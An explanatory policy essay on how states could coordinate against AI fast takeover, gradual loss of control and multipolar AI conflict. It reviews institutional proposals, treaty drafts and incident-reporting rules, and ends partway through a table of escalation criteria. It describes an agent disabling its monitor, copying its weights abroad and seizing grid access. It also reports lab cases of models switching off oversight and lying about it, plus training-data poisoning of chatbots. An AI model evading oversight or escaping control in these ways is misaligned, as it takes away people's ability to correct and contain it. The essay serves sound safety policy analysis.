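# International coordination for three kinds of AI catastrophe: fast takeover, gradual loss of control and conflict among rival AI systems

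## What would each kind of AI catastrophe require of states?

International coordination on AI catastrophe is what states would have to do together to prevent, stop or limit a disaster caused by artificial intelligence. The concern is about general-purpose systems, meaning the large language models behind chatbots and the agents that developers build from them, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Companies in a few countries train the most capable systems, and data centres all over the world run them. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run a copy elsewhere. A serious failure could therefore reach several countries before any government had dealt with it.

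People who write about AI catastrophe describe at least three different disasters. In a fast takeover, one or more AI systems seize decisive power against human wishes within minutes to weeks. In a gradual loss of control, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture over years as AI replaces them, without a single decisive event. In a multipolar AI conflict, harm comes from clashes among AI systems that serve, or have escaped from, rival states or companies. A hotline that helped stop a takeover would do nothing about a slow loss of influence. A government that would willingly share evidence about a runaway program may keep the same evidence from a rival it suspects of an attack.

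### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science written for governments, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. A chatbot that threatens its user, as one early system did, falls far short of this definition. The definition includes an active form, where a system works to defeat human oversight, and a passive form, where people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. The Report's chapter on loss of control deals with the active form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same term for both forms, whether one system is involved or many.

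Fast takeover is the active form of loss of control, and gradual loss is roughly the passive form. Conflict among rival AI systems fits the definition poorly, because two military systems could do enormous damage while each did what its government had set it up to do.

Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 experimental studies of properties that a system would need, such as strategic deception and the ability to replicate. It rated the case for active loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws, chiefly that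 artificial test settings may not predict behaviour in real use. This grade is not a probability, and it is based on systems released up to mid-2025. The study does not cover passive loss of control, so it has no bearing on the gradual scenario.

### Fast takeover

Suppose a company uses an AI agent for its own software research, and training has given the agent a goal nobody intended. On a Friday night, the agent disables the program that monitors it, copies its weights to rented servers in four countries and starts using stolen credentials to get more computing power. By Sunday, copies are running inside the networks of several electricity companies.

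Parts of this scenario have happened in laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, and one in which a model copied to a new server files that researchers had presented as its own weights. As of February 2026, the Report judged that systems could not yet operate alone for long enough to carry out the scenario, or reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. Such judgements go out of date quickly, because the Report also estimated that the length of task that agents can handle was doubling about every seven months.

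Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that some losses of control could outpace human decision-making, though he does not estimate how long governments would have. The people who must act are those who control what the system runs on, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, power supply, factories and robots. Private companies own much of this, so governments would be giving orders to operators in several countries at once.

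He divides the response into containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and threat neutralisation, which removes it. A contained system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, and the emergency starts again if a country restores its networks before those copies are found. States would need to know where copies are running and whether each one has stopped. A single country can undo the work of all the others by refusing to act or by reconnecting too early.

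A system outside everybody's control threatens all states, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Gruetzemacher points out that responding to a system entrenched around the world will require either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty. A government that cannot get a neighbour to shut down a data centre may try to do it itself, and cooperation between them would soon break down.

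### Gradual loss of control

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) tells a story of the slow scenario. Competing firms adopt software to help managers run them. Firms that leave more decisions to the software do better, and the rest follow. After some years the most automated companies trade largely with one another, their staff have left with generous severance pay, and goods are very cheap. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and courts find no grounds to act because consumers are better off. In one version, some countries relax their rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax their rules too or fall behind. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving them, stopping the companies would mean something close to civil war. Eventually people run out of resources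 that they need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a general argument for why such a process might not correct itself. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well at present. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that it is more because these systems have always needed people to function. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and clerks has reason to educate and listen to them. Even a harmful ideology has needed living followers, which limited how much it could harm them.

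If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. Competition encourages companies and states to hand work to AI even if no AI system has hostile aims. A company that keeps humans involved in every decision loses business, and a state that does so may fall behind its rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop a gradual loss of control, because the pressures behind it spread from one part of society to another. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public attitudes. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays its citizens an income, it protects them from poverty, but it then depends on the companies for revenue and the citizens depend on the state. People might also fail to notice the process, because it wouldn't necessarily look like decline. In the paper's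 simple model, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that states stay responsive mainly because they depend on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable. Norway is rich in oil and thoroughly democratic, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its people and needs their labour. Its example suggests that good institutions can outlast a partial loss of dependence on citizens, but doesn't show whether they would outlast a nearly complete one.

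If control were lost gradually, states would have years to act, perhaps decades, but reversing course would become harder as they grew more dependent on AI, and nobody could tell when it would be too late. Parliaments, finance and labour ministries, competition authorities and statistical offices would have to act in many countries at once, since the stricter countries in Critch's scenario lose out when they act alone. They would need figures that all of them accept on how fast human influence is shrinking. States would face each other as economic competitors, each afraid that the others would profit from its restraint, rather than as partners in an emergency or suspects in an attack.

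This makes it hard to accept Gruetzemacher's classing of gradual disempowerment as "accidental" loss of control, alongside automated systems that spiral out of control faster than people can intervene. For the whole class he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Such a cut-off can stop a runaway trading program, but a thirty-year decline in the share of decisions that people make has no clear moment at which to trip it. The slow case still deserves attention because, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control will most likely emerge gradually.

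### Multipolar AI conflict

In Critch's story about war, two countries each build an AI system to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. Each sets its system to retaliate automatically and with full force. One of the systems malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In a second version, people stay in charge but are under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. The system falsely reports one, and the war again kills everyone.

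Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a course of events that tends towards the same outcome whichever person or machine takes each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. In the war story, the process is the deterrence of large threats by large threats. More reliable sensors would make an accident less likely, but Critch also counts the background conditions as causes, namely deep distrust and the lack of any way to de-escalate. Shutting down one faulty system, the obvious remedy in a takeover, may therefore not reduce the danger.

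(He uses "multipolar failure" for any catastrophe with no single responsible agent, and so includes the story of the automated companies. Here that story belongs to gradual loss, and multipolar conflict means clashes between rivals.)

One may object that governments have avoided nuclear war so far, and that an AI good enough to run a war should be good enough to warn its owners against one. This objection makes the version with automatic retaliation somewhat less plausible, since leaders would have to delegate their gravest decision to a system that is bad at it. They might still do so if the system had impressed them at other tasks and a rival seemed to be ahead. The objection is weaker against the version with humans in charge, which requires only that leaders receive a false report and have very little time to decide.

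In a conflict among rival AI systems, military commanders and heads of government may have only minutes to act. Critch notes that slower wars leave more chances for someone to make peace. Commanders and leaders must know whether the attack is real, which system carried it out, and whether anyone ordered it, but the state they suspect will hold much of the evidence.

### Functions, institutions and a first table of demands

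A coordination function is something that several states must be able to do together, and an institution is the body, treaty or office that does it. Two governments could warn each other of an incident through a military hotline, an international agency or a call between officials who know each other, and each would serve the same function. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures include one such function, international shutdowns across several jurisdictions, but he does not specify who would perform it.

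The difference matters because states can set up many new institutions and still leave a necessary function unfilled. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, describes one scenario in which hackers use powerful open models to launch a wave of cyberattacks. The major blocs often ignore attacks on their rivals. Attackers compromise thousands of American servers and use false internet addresses to avoid being traced, and the United States shuts down the infected machines at a cost of billions. New institutions follow quickly. NATO sets up a round-the-clock centre for cyber incidents, the European Union turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force, and a summit on AI draws mostly Western countries. Each may be useful, but none gives the rival blocs a way to establish together who attacked whom.

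Asking what each scenario demands, before asking which body should supply it, gives the following.

| | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Minutes to weeks | Years to decades, with no visible deadline | Minutes in a flash war, longer in a slow one |
| Who must act | Governments and the operators of data centres, networks and power | Parliaments, economic ministries, regulators, statisticians | Military commanders and heads of government |
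| What they must know | Where copies run, and whether they have stopped | How fast human influence is shrinking | Whether the attack is real, who is behind it, whether anyone ordered it |
| Other states are | Partners, if trust holds | Economic competitors | Suspects |
| Functions needed most | Communication within minutes; joint shutdown | Shared long-run measures | Deconfliction; attribution |

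Joint shutdown means stopping a system in several countries at about the same time and confirming that it has stopped. Deconfliction means rules and contacts that keep rivals' forces or systems from colliding or misreading each other. Attribution means establishing which system acted, who operated it and whether a state is responsible. Speed is especially important in both takeover and conflict, but the two differ in what one government can safely tell another. Which functions to build first depends partly on how neatly real events would fit into the three kinds of catastrophe.

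### When the scenarios mix

The three kinds of catastrophe may not arise separately. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) describes how he expects things to go wrong if they do, which is different from his overall forecast. In this scenario, AI advances from transforming the economy to surpassing human ability over six months to three years, and at least three developers are within six months of one another at the start. War between states, misuse by a malicious group, a grab for power by a company or a country, and an AI that escapes control all become serious possibilities at about the same time. Everyone is under pressure and blames somebody else for the race. Hobbhahn thinks it is very hard to predict which danger would strike first.

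Hobbhahn presents this only as a scenario, built on assumed dates and rates of progress. A weaker claim is easier to accept, namely that one kind of catastrophe can look like another at the start or turn into it, and coordination between states has to allow for that.

An official who sees the compromised servers in the first hour has to decide whom to call before anyone can tell her whether the cause is criminals, a rival state's agent or a system that nobody controls any longer. If it is a takeover, she should call every government that hosts a copy, including the one whose addresses appear in the logs, and ask for a shutdown. If that government is attacking, the same call would reveal how much its victim knows. And if hospitals and banks have spent ten years handing their work over to the infected systems, switching them off will do far more damage than any emergency plan allowed for, and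 she will face a gradual loss of control and a fast one at the same time.

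## What functions do existing proposals offer?

Much of the debate about international AI institutions goes back to 2023, when officials of several governments, some international organisations and many AI industry leaders publicly supported creating one. That year, researchers and the United Nations listed the functions such an institution should perform. These lists would be of little help to an official whose servers had been compromised, because most of the people who wrote them wanted to keep developers from building or releasing dangerous systems and wrote much less about the hours after such a system had got loose.

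### The lists of 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) identifies eight functions that states might need to perform together. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing the most capable AI systems, and giving more countries access to them. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data. The paper divides these functions among four possible bodies, including a commission of experts and a shared laboratory for safety research.

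None of the eight functions is emergency response. The list is meant to address misuse, such as someone designing a chemical weapon with AI, and accidents in systems that people have trusted with important work. Rivalry makes both dangers worse, because governments that want to win may not regulate. It makes sense to address these dangers by getting developers everywhere to follow good procedures in advance. A footnote includes responding to unforeseen risks, but as something a developer might do after releasing a model.

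Ho and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive, and parts of it would still be useful in a takeover. A body that monitored compliance and tracked chips would already know where many large data centres were and whom to call. But Ho and colleagues suggest controlling inputs mainly for the longer term. They cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, which would eventually allow many people to obtain dangerous systems.

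Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

Stabilisation and emergency response includes finding weaknesses before an accident exposes them, warning of emergencies and coordinating the response, and keeping relations between states stable enough to avoid an accidental war. This single model therefore covers most of what would be needed in a fast takeover or a conflict among rival AI systems.

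Few people had proposed anything like this. Eleonore Pauwels proposed a Global Foresight Observatory to help governments prepare for new technologies. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board, which would coordinate national regulators and might censor uploads of highly dangerous models. Both would do most of their work before an emergency. Proposals to enforce rules were far more common, and many followed the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

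Maas and Villalobos also anticipate the objection that an international emergency body might respond far too slowly to a misaligned system already in use, or find no effective response. The IAEA's history gives this some support. States founded the agency in 1957, it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and it got its stronger inspection powers only in 1997. But these dates show how slowly states build an institution, not how slowly an established one acts. An emergency body could still be fast enough for a takeover if it only passed on warnings in a form its members had agreed years before, though one that has to debate what to do will probably be too slow.

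The shortage of emergency proposals is also smaller than it looks, because Maas and Villalobos sort by institution, and an institution can have several functions. They file Simon Chesterman's proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency under enforcement, since its main purpose is to hold a red line against weaponised AI, which he takes to include systems at real risk of becoming uncontrollable. Yet the agency would also

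- notify states early of emergencies,
- act as a clearing house for information about rogue systems, and
- develop the forensic skills to identify who was responsible for them.

An official in the first hours of an incident would want all of this. Enforcement proposals also include a plan by Gutierrez for alerts modelled on Interpol's red notices, and an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems. So the ideas existed in 2023, but mostly as secondary duties of bodies designed for other purposes.

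### What the United Nations did with emergency response

In December 2023 an interim report by the UN AI Advisory Body (2023), a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, proposed seven functions for international governance. They included regular assessments of where AI was heading, common safety standards and binding norms of accountability. They also included monitoring risks and coordinating emergency response, which put both on the agenda of an organisation that nearly every state belongs to.

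*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, drops emergency response as a separate recommendation. It recommends a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and expertise, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Emergency response remains only as a line in the mandate of the policy dialogue, under which states would voluntarily share significant AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond. The dialogue would meet twice a year, so states might not hear about an incident there until months after it happened.

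Emergency response is listed with verification and enforcement among the "harder functions" that the world may need if governing AI comes to require more resources and authority. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI held back partly because large international institutions are difficult to build. This is a fair point, since states are more likely to accept a small office than an agency with powers over their data centres, and a small office can grow later. The body also focused on near-term risks and took no view on whether the more pessimistic forecasts were right.

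Still, the report's historical parallels offer little reassurance. The world wars led to the modern international system, and increasingly powerful weapons led to the regimes that limit them. States that waited for a disaster in those cases survived to learn from it, but they might not survive a fast takeover. The report also argues that governance must be global partly so that states can detect and respond to incidents that cross borders, which seems inconsistent with leaving the response for later.

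Existing arrangements did not cover the whole world in 2024. The advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Seven countries (the United States and six of its allies) belonged to all seven initiatives, and 118 countries belonged to none. If an AI system escaped human control and copied itself to a server in one of those 118 countries, the people trying to stop it would be dealing with a government that had taken part in none of these initiatives.

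In the first year or so after the 2023 lists, states and standards bodies mostly expanded what they already had. Ho and colleagues had found early work on standards and expert reports, along with export controls on chips, but little oversight or certification. The number of AI standards from the main technical bodies rose from 58 in 2022 to 117 by the middle of 2024, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The UN General Assembly passed two resolutions in 2024, one on trustworthy AI for development and one on helping countries build expertise. In a more unusual step that year, the United States and China reached an understanding to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. This is directly relevant to Critch's story of two countries that automate their retaliation.

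### A treaty to keep the dangerous system from existing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a much more demanding proposal. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They mainly fear a takeover. They don't think anyone will learn to control such a system before somebody builds it, so they conclude that states should stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

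The draft limits how much computation a developer may use to train a model. Developers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer gives inspectors access to its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
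| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exemptions for uses such as medical technology |

A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty. These limits are strict, given that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

To enforce the limits, governments would have to find the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The threshold follows from how long training would take. Used efficiently, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone with a hidden cluster just under this threshold could therefore do permitted training of 10²² operations in roughly a week, but would have to stay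 hidden for two years to reach 10²⁴, where training is prohibited.

This calculation would no longer hold if algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, 81 times fewer, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, research into more efficient AI chips, and research that would help people evade the inspectors.

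Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. The smallest cluster that the treaty would monitor is twice that size, so inspectors would have to watch people as well. Scher lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, resident auditors in AI companies and automatic review of the companies' code. He thinks this might be feasible while the people able to advance the field number in the thousands or tens of thousands, though he admits that some of the methods are not ready for use. He also expects AI systems to do much of the research before long, which would make monitoring harder because copies of a program are easier to hide than scientists.

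The treaty's governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus. Starting with the two states that matter most is realistic, but the consensus rule creates a central weakness. Either member could block a surprise inspection of itself or a finding that it had broken the treaty, because both need the council's approval. The other would still have its own intelligence services, whose monitoring the draft protects. It could also take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from sabotage by hackers to military strikes on data centres. A state could take these without the council's permission if it had credible evidence and had either tried milder measures first or had no time to. All parties promise in advance not to treat such actions as provocations, but a nuclear power might not keep that promise if another were bombing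 its data centres.

Scher and colleagues assume that the dangerous system does not exist yet. Their draft treaty lets people keep using existing models, and they concede that a system able to do catastrophic harm simply by running would require more invasive controls. If such a system were already outside human control, the treaty would help a little, because governments would know where most of the chips were and could switch them off more easily, but it contains no procedure for finding copies of the system.

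According to the treaty proposal, neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough as of mid-2025 to agree to it. The proposal therefore outlines a gradual route. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration, including a pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials and give advance notice of large training runs, and would agree to limits and bans only later. The early steps would do more to prevent a conflict between rivals than to prevent a takeover, and they would be useful even without the treaty.

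### Does any list provide for gradual loss of control?

Of the functions on these lists, scientific assessment most obviously fits gradual loss of control. The UN's proposed panel would report every year on the risks of AI. Joseph Bak-Coleman and others have argued for a panel to study how information technologies, including language models, affect the world's social, economic and political systems. These effects are close to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Bak-Coleman and his colleagues warn that the panel would have a harder job than climate scientists do, because companies restrict access to the data. A panel of this type also informs governments without telling them what to do, so they could ignore it even if it reported for twenty years that people were losing influence.

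A few proposals go further, though none was designed for this scenario. Robert Trager and others suggest an organisation that would certify countries that oversee AI properly. Members would put up trade barriers against countries that failed, and against those whose supply chains used AI from uncertified places. This would reduce the competitive pressure to relax rules in Critch's story, because lax countries would find it harder to sell abroad. The proposed standards concern the oversight of AI, but the same barriers could in principle enforce a rule that people, not AI, must make certain decisions. States would first have to agree on such a rule, which would probably be harder than enforcing it.

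Sharing the benefits of AI also seems relevant. The UN's global fund would help poorer countries obtain computing power and data, and Stafford and Trager consider whether the leading AI country could discourage a race by sharing its wealth with the others. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incomes paid by the state would not give people back their influence, and the same is true of shared money and access. The lists include wider use of AI as a benefit, which it usually is, but in a gradual loss of control it also spreads the harm.

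The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would gain time by stopping companies from training more capable general-purpose systems. It makes exceptions for products such as self-driving cars, and companies could still replace their staff with the systems they already have. How much time the treaty gained would depend on how much of the economy existing systems could take over, which nobody knows. In their commentary, though not in the treaty itself, Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might refuse to lift the halt until they had dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power. That would tie an international rule on AI to the state of society, which is needed to address gradual loss of control.

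None of these proposals specifies how to measure human influence, how much of it people can safely lose, or what governments must do once people have lost that much. This may be partly because people tend to see the matter as domestic. Ho and colleagues, for instance, leave the distribution of AI's gains and losses mainly to national governments. That would be reasonable if each country could act alone without ending up worse off for it.

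### The lists side by side

| Proposal | Danger it mainly assumes | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Misuse and accidents | Standards, monitoring and control of inputs, all in advance | Expert consensus | Monitoring and control of inputs, to ease rivalry |
| Maas and Villalobos | None in particular, as a review | Early warning and response, with few proposals | Scientific assessment; trade barriers that states could adapt | Confidence-building measures, mostly without an institution |
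| Chesterman's agency | Weaponised or uncontrollable AI | Early notification, clearing house | Nothing specific | Forensics; a red line on weapons |
| UN AI Advisory Body, interim report | Weak governance and unequal benefits | Risk monitoring and coordinated emergency response | Regular assessment | Emergency response, if rivals took part |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, final report | Near-term risks and unequal benefits | Voluntary sharing of incidents | Yearly scientific report, policy dialogue | Little, since its AI office would focus on civilian uses |
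| Scher and colleagues | Takeover by a superintelligence | Limits on training, chips and research | A delay, while existing AI spreads | Secure lines and a no-first-use pledge in the early stages |

Several entries in the takeover and conflict columns would be useful only to someone who already knew whether a takeover or a conflict was happening. Chesterman's agency could warn states that something was wrong and later help identify the culprit, but in between, states would have to work out together what they were facing. The closest procedure for this is the draft treaty's process for disputes. A government worried about another's conduct notifies it, and the other government has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. Five days is quick for diplomacy but longer than the weekend that the agent in the previous section's example needed to get from one company's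 servers into the electricity grid.

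## When must one state warn others?

A government that discovers a dangerous AI incident has to decide, before it knows much about what happened, whether to tell other governments. It may have good reasons to keep quiet, since the news could embarrass a national company or reveal a weakness to a rival. Despite similar concerns, states have agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, but no worldwide agreement requires them to give warning of AI incidents.

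### Nuclear accidents

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials did not warn other countries. Two days later, staff at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. By then people elsewhere in Europe had lost two days in which they could have taken precautions.

States adopted the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It entered into force a month later, once Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway had agreed to be bound. The IAEA took decades to get its stronger inspection powers, so a duty to warn seems much easier to agree on than a right to inspect, at least just after a disaster.

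A state must give notice of an accident if

- the accident involves a listed type of facility or activity, run by the state or by anyone under its jurisdiction or control,
- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to, and
- the material has crossed a border or may cross one, and could affect radiation safety in another state.

"Likely" and "may" mean that a government cannot wait for proof that anyone has been harmed. Gomez, Ball and colleagues point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) that the duty does not depend on how severe the accident is at home. The seven-level scale for nuclear events was introduced four years after the duty, and governments use it to inform the public, not to decide whether to notify other states.

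The state must "forthwith" tell the agency and the countries that may be affected what kind of accident has happened, and when and where. The agency passes this on to its other members. The state must then promptly supply whatever details it has, such as the "assumed or established cause", the composition of the release, weather data, monitoring results and planned protective measures, and send updates. A government can therefore report a guess about the cause and correct it later. Every party must also name a contact point that is available at all hours.

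The convention has gaps that matter for AI. The facilities and activities it covers do not include nuclear weapons, although states may choose to report accidents outside the list. It sets no penalty for late notice, and a state can opt out of binding dispute settlement. The main deterrent to staying silent is that other countries can detect the radiation with their own equipment.

### Outbreaks of disease

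An outbreak is harder to recognise than an exploding reactor. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization's members adopted in 2005, therefore include a procedure for deciding whether an event is worth reporting. Gomez and colleagues consider the Regulations the most mature system of its kind. In Annex 2, national officials find four questions:

1. Is the event's effect on public health serious?
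2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country must notify the World Health Organization if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and another 24 hours to report it. The fourth question is clever because it makes the risk of trade restrictions, a common reason for hiding outbreaks, count as a reason to report them.

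A country must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS, without going through the questions. The duty to report does not depend on having confirmed the cause, because the test covers events "caused by or associated with" a listed disease or a new pathogen.

Notifying is separate from declaring an emergency, which the organisation's Director-General does later, if at all. Governments can therefore warn others early without first agreeing on how alarmed everyone should be. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, called a pandemic emergency.

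### Where AI differs

A company is usually the first to learn of an AI incident. The nuclear convention covers companies too, because a state answers for those under its jurisdiction, but a government cannot warn others about an incident it has not been told about. Gomez and colleagues call this problem detection asymmetry. Developers can see nearly all the early signs of most kinds of incident, but they have the least incentive to report them. Hospitals, banks and the police may see the harm, but not the event that led to it.

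Other countries may also have nothing to detect. If thieves copy a model's weights, the original file stays where it was and instruments abroad register nothing. The theft could stay hidden for a long time, as ordinary hacks have. In the SolarWinds campaign, attackers had access for about fourteen months before anyone discovered them, and around 18,000 organisations received compromised software updates in that time. A government that hid a similar incident might reasonably expect to get away with it, which the Soviet government could not after Chernobyl.

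A duty on developers would leave gaps, because developers miss things as well. The Pravda network, a group of more than 280 websites linked to Russian military intelligence, published propaganda in bulk so that AI companies would collect it as training data. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33% of the time. Gomez and Machado write in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some influence campaigns of this type left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence services and journalists found them. A warning system for AI therefore needs a way for intelligence services and journalists to report too.

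Public records of AI incidents are too slow to replace warnings between states. Most entries in the AI Incident Database, the largest public collection, appear weeks or months after the event. The OECD's monitor takes one to four days, but it relies on news articles, so it misses incidents that the press hasn't reported. In over a third of recent incidents, nobody has identified the developer.

States also have not agreed on what they would report. The OECD proposes to call an event an AI incident if it has led to harm and an AI hazard if it plausibly could. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and some near-harms. The two laws that matter most for developers of advanced models use different definitions again, which mostly cover events that have already caused harm.

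### Rules that wait for harm

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or
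- serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, uses the term "critical safety incident". Developers have 15 days from discovery to report one to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. The law covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
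- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the rule on deception applies before anyone has come to harm.

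Suppose a company in California finds that somebody has stolen the weights of its best model. Under this law, it has no duty to report the theft until someone dies or gets hurt as a result, and it would probably never find out if that happened. If the attackers use the model in a cyberattack that injures patients at a hospital in another country, the hospital will not know which model they used, so neither it nor the company will know that the theft must now be reported.

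The reporting rules work slightly better for the agent described earlier, which spread from one company's servers to four countries over a weekend. It disabled its monitoring program, so the rule on deception might apply. The company would still have up to 15 days to report unless it recognised an immediate danger to life. Under the AI Act, the attack on the electricity companies would become reportable as an infrastructure incident only after it had seriously disrupted the supply.

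Gomez and colleagues argue that governments should hear of an event before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the event and its effects. They name three such cases: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of a dangerous model's weights, if nobody has confirmed that the weights are contained; and a system that has escaped its developer's control.

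The European position is somewhat better than the Act alone suggests. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers, signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days, even if they only reasonably suspect that their model was involved. The Act's clause on fundamental rights can also apply without any death or damage. But someone would have to work out which legal obligation the incident had breached, and an engineer responding to an emergency is poorly placed to do that.

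Earlier reporting will produce more false alarms, and Gomez and colleagues accept that needless escalation causes disruption and reduces trust in the system. This would be a serious objection if every warning led to a shutdown, but it is weaker against a notice like the nuclear one, which passes on known facts and leaves the recipient to decide what to do. Reporting in stages can keep the first notice easy to prepare. Under the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, operators in essential sectors send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

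Both AI laws also treat incidents one at a time. Stricter European rules require banks and other financial firms to add up smaller failures that share a cause and occur within six months of each other. Neither AI law requires developers to report near misses as such. Aviation collects them, and its investigators are not allowed to assign blame, which makes people more willing to come forward.

A company that obeys either law informs an authority in Brussels or California, but that does not ensure that governments elsewhere hear about the incident.

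### Eight criteria for escalation

Gomez and colleagues designed a procedure to decide when an incident needs action beyond the country where it was first noticed. They compared the European and Californian rules with those for disease, disasters, finance, aviation and other fields, considered 27 possible factors and settled on eight criteria. The procedure has three possible results: escalation, which mobilises an international response; an alert, which gives other countries information or support; and discarding the case, which means it needs no international action.

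| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Was AI a causal factor? | If not, discard. If the evidence is weak, keep the case and look for more |
| 2. Scope | Does the case belong to an excluded field, such as defence? | The framework excludes none |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has there been expert-level weapons help, an uncontained leak of dangerous weights, or a loss of the developer's confirmed ability to correct or stop the system? | Any yes: escalate |
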